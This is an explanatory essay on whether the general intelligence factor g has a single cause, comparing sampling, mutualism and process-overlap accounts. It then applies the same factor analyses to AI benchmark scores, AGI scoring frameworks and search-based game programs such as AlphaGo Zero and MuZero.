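Human test scores are an obvious place to look for the single underlying property that Dhar and colleagues doubt exists. The general factor, *g*, may cause the scores or only summarise them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. The readings of several thermometers carried from room to room rise and fall together because the temperature causes all of them. An economic index summarises many numbers that move together, but it doesn't cause any company to do well.

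If *g* is like the index, the scores must correlate for some other reason, and psychologists have proposed three detailed explanations.

### Many small parts

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used scores produced by throwing dice to show that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, each with a variance of 1 across people. Every test uses a random selection of these elements, and a person's score is the sum of their values on them. If two tests each use 500 elements, they share 250 on average. Each test then has a variance of 500, of which 250 is shared, so the tests correlate at 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5.

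In general, if one test uses a share *p* of *N* elements and another uses a share *q*, they have *pqN* elements in common, and

r = pqN ÷ √(pN × qN) = √(pq).

Tests that use 81%, 49% and 25% of the elements will therefore have pairwise correlations of 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35. These are the pairwise products of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, exactly as if the tests had those loadings on a single general ability. Four such tests would also pass Spearman's check. Tests that use more elements also have higher loadings, which is roughly what Jensen found for complex tests.

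jordantgh, in *G Factor Thoughts*, a note posted on GitHub, accepts all this but replies that a factor can have many parts and still be real. Height is the sum of leg, torso and head length, and nobody doubts that people have heights. That is a fair point about the word "real". But nobody can make a person taller without lengthening some part, and if *g* is a sum of this kind, a builder would have to improve the elements themselves.

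*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues) summarises three more specific objections from Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, though they seem to need the same elements, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Third, brain damage can be very selective, as in amnesia, whereas losing a random tenth of the elements should lower every score. In their 2017 review, van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the facts behind these objections are robust. The third objection does seem to rule out purely random sampling, but not a version in which memory tests draw on elements that lie close together in the brain.

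### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different account, called mutualism. They compare the mind to a lake. A lake with clear water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish, and someone who measured many lakes might extract a general factor of lake quality. Biologists would not need to look for a single cause, because the parts of a lake affect one another. Similarly, a better memory helps a child learn strategies, and better strategies help her use her memory. The equation is

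dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the level of ability *i*, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. An ability grows quickly at first and slows as it nears its limit, but help from the other abilities lets it grow past Kᵢ. It stops growing when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3, and every M was 0.05. An average ability therefore settles where x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x, which gives 12, four times what it would reach alone. The limits were independent, so a person with a high limit for one ability was no more likely to have a high limit for another. Yet the final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well.

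In the solution to the equations, each final ability equals its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits, with the total divided by 1.05. That sum is the same for all of one person's abilities, so the abilities correlate at 0.51. But the sum has no single source, since it may be high in one person because of a high limit for memory and in another because of a high limit for language.

When the researchers made abilities help each other more within four groups (0.08) than between them (0.02), the scores yielded four group factors with a general factor above them, as in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They also showed that equal mutual help and a causal *g* with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations, so testing adults once can't distinguish the two explanations, however many people are tested. The agreement between test batteries and the general factor in genes can't distinguish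 them either, because if abilities help each other, a gene that raised the limit on one would slightly raise them all.

### A few shared bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. Unlike Thomson, they think some processes are more likely to be shared than others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that tests draw more often on general executive processes, such as controlling attention, than on processes specific to words or shapes. A verbal test and a spatial test may share several executive processes but few other processes.

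The executive processes can also act as bottlenecks, because strength in other skills doesn't make up for weakness in them. Suppose someone gets the executive part of a spatial puzzle right 60% of the time and the spatial part right 90% of the time. She solves 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of such puzzles. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 60%, while getting the executive part right 90% of the time would raise it to 81%. Someone with poor executive control will therefore do badly on many kinds of test. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* credits the theory with explaining ability differentiation, the finding that tests correlate less among people of high ability. On this account, their executive processes are good enough that their scores depend more on the skills specific to each test.

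In support of the theory, *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) reports that people did worse on abstract matrix puzzles when something else occupied their executive control, but not when it occupied their short-term storage of words or images. However, the paper notes that the theory does not specify exactly which executive functions are involved. This matters because if every test used the same executive process, that process would be a causal *g*.

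In *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021) tested three candidates for these processes: inhibiting a response, shifting between tasks, and removing old items from working memory. General processing speed was moderately related to fluid intelligence, but the parts of the scores specific to the three processes were only weakly and inconsistently related to it. The theory may still be right about other processes, but these three were among the most obvious candidates.

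### Following people over time

Mutualism and a causal *g* predict different patterns of growth. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on reasoning with matrix puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. If *g* causes both scores, growth in *g* should account for growth in both. If Cattell is right that people use reasoning to acquire knowledge, better reasoners should gain more vocabulary, but a larger vocabulary should not improve reasoning. If mutualism is right, each ability should help the other grow.

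They found that people who started with larger vocabularies improved more at the puzzles, and that people who started better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. The effects were small, accounting for 4.1% and 2.1% of the differences in gains. Even so, on one standard measure, mutualism was about 20 million times more likely than either rival to be the best of the three models.

The result is less decisive than that number makes it sound, because the number depends partly on how the *g* model treats age. When Kievit and colleagues let age affect both *g* and the separate tests, mutualism's advantage on a second measure fell from 29 points to 7, or odds of roughly 35 to 1.

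A defender of causal *g* can also explain some of the pattern by measurement error. Suppose two people get the same score on the puzzles, but one has a much larger vocabulary. If both tests are imperfect measures of one ability, she probably scored below her ability on the puzzles and will do better next time, even if her vocabulary never helps her reason. A well-specified *g* model should account for this, but Kievit and colleagues acknowledge that theirs, with only one test of each kind, was relatively simplistic. Good teaching could also improve both vocabulary and reasoning without either affecting the other.

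*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same two-way pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8, who were tested three times. Simulations showed that data of this kind could have favoured the other models if those had been true. This makes a fluke unlikely, but the study only observed children and did not change one ability to see whether the other changed too.

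Gilles Gignac argues that if mutualism were true, *g* should strengthen as children's abilities have time to help each other, but it is already about as strong in small children as in older ones. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is wrong. Nancy Bayley found in 1949 that scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18. This fits mutualism, because the final levels in its equation don't depend on the starting levels. But tests for babies may measure different things from later tests. Kievit and colleagues think *g* and mutualism most likely work together, with mutual help amplifying differences that exist from an early age.

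### What training does

Improving one ability mostly doesn't improve others, although we might expect it to if abilities help each other or share processes. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on 11,430 people who had practised tasks online for six weeks. The participants improved at every task they practised, but not at other tasks, even closely related ones. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues pooled studies of working-memory training and found no convincing improvement in reasoning when the comparison group had also been given an activity.

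Jensen would expect this, since in his view practice improves a skill without changing *g*. It is a problem for Thomson's model if practice strengthens the elements. Improving all 500 elements in test A would improve 250 of test B's, so B should gain half as much. Thomson's defenders have to say that people mostly learn tricks that work only in the practised task, which is plausible. Process overlap theory has a similar problem if executive processes respond to practice, because working-memory training should then widen the bottleneck.

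Mutualism is more consistent with the weak transfer that psychologists observe. In the 16-ability simulation, raising one limit by 1 point would raise that ability by 1.14 points and each of the others by only 0.19. Practice that raised an ability without changing its limit would have no lasting effect. van der Maas and colleagues point out that sparse, weak links between abilities are enough to produce the positive correlations, which also fits weak transfer. The drawback is that it is hard to think of a training result that would refute the theory.

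Schooling is a much longer intervention. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) studied people in Scotland who took an intelligence test at 11 and a set of tests around age 70. Those with more schooling did better than their childhood scores predicted, but the advantage was in particular tests rather than in *g*. If schooling caused this advantage, it can raise some of the scores that make up *g* without raising whatever those scores have in common.

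### The brain regions that hard tasks share

Researchers can look for a single mechanism more directly with brain scans. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* describes the multiple-demand network, mainly frontal and parietal regions that people use in many kinds of task, including remembering, holding back a response and switching attention. According to *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions*, damage to the frontal lobes lowers fluid intelligence, particularly when it affects this network. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that damage to the network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to language regions predicted a loss of verbal fluency.

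The network's borders are less clear. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022) compared 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal damage did worse on Raven's matrices, and damage on the right had the larger effect. But the multiple-demand network also extends into the parietal lobes on both sides.

Loss of fluid intelligence does not explain every failure at complex tasks. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal damage who did well on intelligence tests but could not organise a simple round of shopping errands. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) notes that loss of fluid intelligence predicts problems with several standard laboratory tasks but not with a more naturalistic one. Some of what people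 call planning therefore seems separable from the reasoning that intelligence tests measure.

Defenders of causal *g* can interpret the multiple-demand network as a single mechanism, and defenders of process overlap theory can interpret it as the site of several executive processes. Lesion studies are limited as evidence for either theory, because they show what people need in order to solve problems but not why healthy people differ. Similarly, removing the fuel pump stops any petrol car, but fuel pumps don't explain why some cars are faster than others.

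### Differences across the whole brain

Studies of healthy people increasingly look at connections throughout the brain. Aron Barbey and colleagues compared five theories of how the brain produces intelligence and found that the whole-brain theory predicted scores best (University of Illinois, *Study*, 2022). *The network architecture of general intelligence* (2026) links *g* in 831 adults to weak, long-range connections and a "small-world" layout, in which most links are local but a few long ones keep distant regions only a few steps apart.

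A much larger study, published the same month, contradicts part of this. M. Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and colleagues analysed resting brain scans of 5,937 children and 847 adults, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*. None of nine whole-brain measures, including small-worldness, had a meaningful relationship with general ability, but measures of how individual regions connect to their neighbours did predict it. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* (2024), an earlier analysis of four datasets, also found no link with small-worldness, but it found no consistent link with particular regions either. *Intrinsic brain mapping of cognitive abilities* (Di Plinio, Perrucci and colleagues, 2025) links fluid intelligence to efficiency in sensory and motor regions, which are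 not the regions identified in the lesion studies.

The largest study, *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026), mapped the brain's wiring in 38,824 people instead of measuring its activity. Its measure of the number of connections was significantly related to *g* in 72 of 85 regions. This fits Jensen's idea that *g* is a quality of the whole brain, but it fits equally well with *g* being a sum of many separate parts. The associations were also small, typically about 0.18 for the whole network, which accounts for about 3% of the differences in *g*. Larger brains also have more of these connections, and adjusting for the size of each region reduced the average regional association from 0.10 to 0.03.

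If *g* had a single cause, test scores would not correlate among people who had the same amount of that cause. Total brain volume, one of the best-established candidates, correlates with *g* at about 0.3. Suppose two tests each load on *g* at 0.7, so they correlate at 0.49, and brain volume affects them only through *g*. Among people with identical brain volumes, the tests would still correlate at 0.47, so brain volume explains very little of why scores correlate.

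### A study that could decide it

The evidence against a separate general-intelligence organ is stronger than the evidence against a general property of the brain. van der Maas and colleagues allow that a causal *g*, shared processes and abilities strengthening one another could all contribute to the correlations. Sarraf and colleagues also propose a mixture, in which one *g* is a cause of fluid reasoning and a second only summarises knowledge-based abilities, though their evidence is indirect.

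Researchers could make more progress by changing one ability in a randomly chosen group of children and following the others for years, with several tests of each. The accounts then differ in what they predict:

| Account | Why scores correlate | Effect of raising vocabulary alone |
|---|---|---|
| Causal *g* | One property affects every test | None on reasoning |
| Thomson's sampling | Tests share many small elements | Tests that use the improved elements rise at once |
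| Mutualism | Abilities help each other grow | Reasoning grows faster in the following years |
| Process overlap | Tests share a few executive processes | None on reasoning, unless an executive process improved too |

To tell whether *g* is a single cause or reflects several executive processes, the researchers would also have to improve one executive process. If *g* is a single cause, any broad improvement should be larger on tests with higher loadings on *g*. If there are several executive processes, improving each one should raise scores on a different set of tests.

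If the link that Kievit and colleagues found is entirely causal, raising vocabulary by half a standard deviation would raise gains in reasoning by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The study would need roughly 1,600 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Owen's study had enough people, but they trained for only six weeks, and mutualism is a theory about how abilities develop over years of childhood.

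## What the test scores of AI systems show

AI developers test each new model on standard sets of questions, known as benchmarks, and usually publish the scores. Researchers can analyse these scores much as psychologists analyse people's test results. If models differ mainly in one general ability, those that do well on one benchmark should do well on the others.

AI models that do well on one task mostly do well on others. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, compared 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They accounted for the scores with three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, meaning how well a model predicts the next token. Models that were better at predicting text were only slightly better at reasoning, with a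 correlation of 0.22 between the two factors (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.53). Models with extra training in following instructions tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) and to predict text worse (−0.50). One would expect this, because training a model to give good answers moves it away from predicting what people would write.

Twenty-nine models is a small sample, and several were different sizes of the same design, such as the four versions of GPT-3. The three factors also reproduced the correlations poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard measure of fit where psychologists usually want at least 0.90.

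Larger studies have found one strong factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard in 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had grouped the tests by abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but the scores did not fit those groups. Beneath the general factor, they found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. According to Krakauer, they thought the scores showed achievement more than intelligence, because the scores resembled crystallised ability and showed little sign of fluid ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive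 Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single general factor, among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

The three-factor and one-factor results may be compatible. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with one another, as Thurstone's did, so there could be a general factor above them. Based on those correlations, comprehension would have a loading of 1.00 on the general factor, reasoning 0.51 and language modelling 0.43, though these figures are very uncertain with so few models. Ilić and Gignac used mostly exam questions, and leaving out raw text prediction probably made the models' abilities look more uniform.

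Krakauer found the strongest general factor so far, using scores he collected for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of his table was empty, because developers stop using old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover exam questions in many subjects, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance, far above the 40–60% typical for people.

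### Release date, size and training data

A general factor this strong can appear without any general ability, because newer models score higher on all the benchmarks. Suppose scores on five benchmarks all rise by 20 points a year for three years, and each model's scores also vary around the trend by chance, independently on each benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If developers release models at a steady rate, the trend contributes a variance of 300 to each benchmark and chance contributes 100. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 300 ÷ 400 = 0.75, and the first component accounts for 80% of the variance. But among models released on the same day, a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its scores on the others.

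Krakauer tested whether release dates explain the general factor by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below it. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. The remaining differences still had an average correlation of 0.71 across benchmarks, and the first component still accounted for 77% of their variation. Release dates therefore inflate the general factor but don't create it. The 77% figure is rough because a straight line leaves some of the trend behind if progress was uneven, and also removes any real gains in general ability that came with time.

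Larger models also tend to do better across tasks. Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters (a network's adjustable numbers). An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. The logarithm of the number of parameters predicted about 47% of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a proxy for size.

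He therefore built a model in which size affects several abilities and those abilities affect the scores. It produced three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But Kearns had changed two things at once, because he also assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. For a test with four possible answers, where guessing gives 25%, he would replace a score *B* with

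log[(B − 0.25) ÷ (1 − B)],

give or take a constant and a scale. An improvement from 90% to 95% then counts for 2.7 times as much as one from 50% to 55%. When he used the curve without including size, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve split the general factor, and the information about size had little to do with it.

Kearns also tested whether his method could predict scores on a task he had left out. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that extracts principal components, but a difference that large would often arise by chance (p = 0.64). His method did better on measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, so including size may be worthwhile. But the evidence that size accounts for the general factor is weak, and a correlation of 0.48 remains after removing the effect of size.

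Even if size did account for the factor, Kearns's word "illusory" would be an odd one for it. Jensen thought of *g* as a property of the whole brain that affects every ability, and size is a property of the whole network. The number of parameters predicts Kearns's dominant factor much better than brain volume predicts *g* in people, where a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the differences in *g*. Developers can also train the same design at several sizes and compare the results, which nobody can do with brains. On this point, the case for a general cause is stronger for machines than for people.

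Training data are the hardest of these explanations to test. Developers choose different text, which could explain why some models do better than others. A developer who adds more textbooks, for example, may improve a model's answers in chemistry, history and law together. Benchmark questions also leak into training text, and a model trained on many of them will score well on many tests. Krakauer adds that companies know which benchmarks matter and work to improve their scores on them. Burnell and colleagues found almost no relation between the amount of training text and any of their three factors. However, they knew the amount for only 19 models, most of which were trained on between 300 and 400 billion tokens, and the amount of text is a poor guide to its content.

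### Whether generality has declined

Krakauer also claims that the general factor rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models released from September 2024. The last group includes some of the first models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. He suggests that a second dimension was emerging, separating models that search for an answer from models that recall one.

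The 64% figure is not evidence for this. When four models take four unrelated benchmarks, the first component accounts for about 60% of the variance on average, because so few points nearly always line up to some extent. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot confirm a second factor with four models. When he adds models one at a time to a growing set, the first component stays above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%.

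Krakauer replies that the many early models hide the decline in the growing set. He puts more weight on a comparison with five benchmarks, in which the first component's share of the variance falls from 92% to 77% between two groups of seven models. That is better evidence, but the share can also fall because the models become more alike in general ability. Suppose each score is a general ability plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points among the models, two benchmarks correlate at 100 ÷ 109 = 0.92, and the first component of five accounts for 93% of the variance. If that standard deviation falls to 5, the correlation is 25 ÷ 34 = 0.74 and the first component accounts for 79%, though no model has specialised in anything. The average score of Krakauer's models rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups, which left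 less room for their scores to differ.

Krakauer also argues for specialisation from the correlations between benchmarks that remain after he removes the first component from all 19 models' scores. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that models gain ability in one area by losing it in another, for example gaining in coding and losing in knowledge. But removing the component forces the average to be close to this value. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so what is left of each model's five scores must sum to almost zero. Five quantities that sum to zero and vary equally must have an average correlation of −0.25.

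The exceptions were competition mathematics and graduate science, which still correlated at 0.59 after he removed the component, and school arithmetic and programming, which correlated at 0.53. These pairs could reflect group factors beneath a general one, like the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. But the first pair's correlation was unstable, at 0.92 in the earlier group of seven models and 0.13 in the later one.

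### One number for each model

A strong general factor makes it reasonable to rank models by a single number. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which also solves the problem of missing scores. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and predicts the score as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 88%, and one at 130 should score 12%. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores together. This puts two models on the same scale even if they have never taken the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they did take.

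The index is calculated as if ability had a single dimension, so a steady rise in it cannot show that there is only one. If models improved at programming but not at understanding pictures, the index would still rise, by an amount that depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for a second dimension and found one. It separated models that were good at long tasks with tools, but weaker at mathematics and vision, from models with the opposite pattern. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

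### Ten abilities instead of one

A general factor describes how models differ, so it can't show that they all lack an ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) look for such gaps in *A Definition of AGI* by scoring each model against a person. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and give each a maximum of 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI.

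| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model could store anything lasting from its conversations, so neither could recall what it had discussed with a tester the day before or what document format they had agreed on the previous week.

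For text, the changes from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fit the idea of a general ability fairly well. Mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing all improved a lot. If GPT-5 had got full marks in mathematics but stayed at GPT-4's level in reading, that would have counted against the idea. But the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. The gains in vision and hearing are also of a different kind, because the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not take in pictures or sound. Developers had to add those abilities, since greater skill with text would not have supplied them.

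The total depends heavily on how the designers divided the points. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, speed is worth 10, and prediction isn't listed. GPT-5 gets the full planning point for problems such as arranging a trip to three cities with limited flights. Hendrycks and colleagues give the ten abilities equal weight to reward breadth, which is reasonable, but someone who cares about long projects could justify giving memory and planning most of the points. They also say the score doesn't directly predict what AI will automate.

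The paper specifies kinds of task rather than an automatic test, and anyone can check by hand whether a model does them. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so the 57% is the score of GPT-5, the best-known model of a year earlier.

### How much one weak ability should count

With an ordinary average, a model can make up for having no memory by being excellent at mathematics. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it shouldn't be able to, because reasoning, memory and perception depend on one another and the weakest can limit the whole. He therefore uses stricter averages. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is 10 divided by the sum of 1 ÷ each score. If a system scores 80% on nine abilities, the effect of the tenth is as follows:

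| Tenth ability | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 65% | 47% |
| 1% | 72% | 52% | 9% |
| 0% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

All three are cases of one formula,

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores. It gives the ordinary average at *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 drops to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%.)

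These figures depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. A score of 0 would reduce half of the range to 0, so Fourati replaces it with 0.0001%, which he says is small enough not to affect the results. He could equally have chosen 1%, since nobody can measure the difference between a memory score of 1% and one of 0.0001%. With 1% for GPT-5's memory storage, the total would have been about 36%.

Fourati also considers a model like GPT-5 but with a score of 30% for memory storage. The ordinary average would rise by 3 points, to 60%, while his measure would more than double, to about 54%. Whether that is sensible depends on how much the abilities limit each other. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics without being able to store any memories, so the lack of storage did not limit its answers to mathematics questions. It could well limit performance in a month-long job that requires remembering what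 went wrong in the first week. A stricter average is right for work that needs every ability, but it is too harsh when only a few are needed, and neither formula measures which kind of work is more common.

Fourati supports this by noting that GPT-5 scored 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to its 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because scores on a puzzle set depend on how hard its designers made the puzzles.

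### Comparing the profiles with people's

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed another list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Its ten faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It puts planning under executive functions, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues put it under reasoning. Both lists divide intelligence into about ten parts, but the parts differ, which is a reason to treat both lists as convenient ways of dividing up tests.

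Google DeepMind's protocol has three stages. Testers first give an AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions they keep private. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults. Finally, they work out where the system falls in the distribution of human scores for each faculty. Many of the necessary tests did not exist, so Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes in a public hackathon for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

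A percentage score can be misleading without human scores to compare it with. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten AI models pattern puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, in pictures and in text. In the multiple-choice text version, GPT-5 got 54% right, while nine people averaged 43%. On the picture version, people averaged 81%. The models, unlike people, did better with text than with pictures.

The researchers also tested the models on finding tokens hidden in boxes. A token never returns to a box where it has already been found, so a good player remembers what each box has contained. Eleven people scored 0.96 on an easy picture version and 0.88 on a hard one. They did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so remembering was the difficult part for them. The models always had this record, and several still scored close to zero on the hard pictures. GPT-5 scored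 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information, so its difficulty was in using the information in the pictures.

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released a few months after GPT-5, got a perfect score on the easy pictures and 0.79 on the hard ones. Its hard-picture score varied widely across three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.41 on the easy pictures with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have scored close to human level or close to zero.

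A model's profile can also change with how people test it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for adaptation, which they illustrate with the Wisconsin card sorting test, where a player has to work out from feedback that the rule for matching cards has changed. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, and found that they did best at card sorting, with several reaching the human range. Haznitrama's team kept the whole history of moves in the model's input and told it the possible rules in advance, which may account for some of the difference.

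The same question arises for memory. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. A harness that saved notes after each conversation and put the relevant ones into the next would probably earn GPT-5 some points for storing memories, even though its network would be unchanged.

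## What happened when prediction, planning and reasoning were built

Developers can give a model an ability by adding a separate part, such as a harness that saves notes to serve as memory, or by training, which is how GPT-5 improved at mathematics. They have built prediction, planning and reasoning in both ways. Board games are the clearest place to start, because researchers can switch off one part of a game-playing program and measure how much worse it plays.

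### Search in board games

A Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10¹⁷⁰, so no program can try every sequence. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started from the rules alone. For any position, its single neural network predicted which moves were promising and who would probably win.

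A hand-written search program used these predictions. It explored continuations one at a time, and at each position it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n).

Here Q is the average result so far of continuations that began with the move, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). P is the probability the network gives the move, N is how many times the search has tried any move from this position, n is how many times it has tried this one, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has P = 0.6, 80 tries and an average of 0.50, so its value is 0.50 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 81 = 0.57. Move B has P = 0.3, 11 tries and an average of 0.40, so its value is 0.40 + 0.3 × 10 ÷ 12 = 0.65. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average, because B has hardly been explored.

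AlphaGo Zero then played against itself, and after each game training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The formula also includes a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. In it, v is the result the network predicted, z is the actual result, p is the probability the network gave each move, and π is the share of tries the search gave that move. The network learned to guess immediately what the search had needed 1,600 tries to find, and the next search started from that better guess.

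After 36 hours of this, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee, and it ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips where the older program had used 48, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). It later beat that version 100 games to 0. But its strength depended on search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives its Elo rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, compared with about 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about 10 to 1. A lead of 2,130 points would mean odds of about 200,000 to 1, which nobody could check by playing games, but the trained network alone was clearly weaker than the best humans, while the whole system was far stronger.

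The open-source Go program KataGo plays better the more it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates its rating at 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, 3,063 with 8 tries per move, and 4,500 with 512. That is about 240 points for each doubling between 8 and 512. But search didn't remove all of KataGo's weaknesses. An opponent trained for the same study beat it in most games even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, though human amateurs could easily beat that opponent.

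Better predictions also reduce the amount of search a program needs. AlphaZero used almost the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separately trained network for each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish without losing any. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its network directed the search to the most promising lines of play.

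### Learning the model, and removing the search

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out which position each move would lead to. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, had to learn this. One function turned the board or screen into an internal summary. A second predicted the reward and the next summary after an action, and a third predicted good moves and the eventual result. The summaries didn't have to resemble the game as long as they led to correct predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a record for the average result on 57 Atari video games, where it had no rules to consult.

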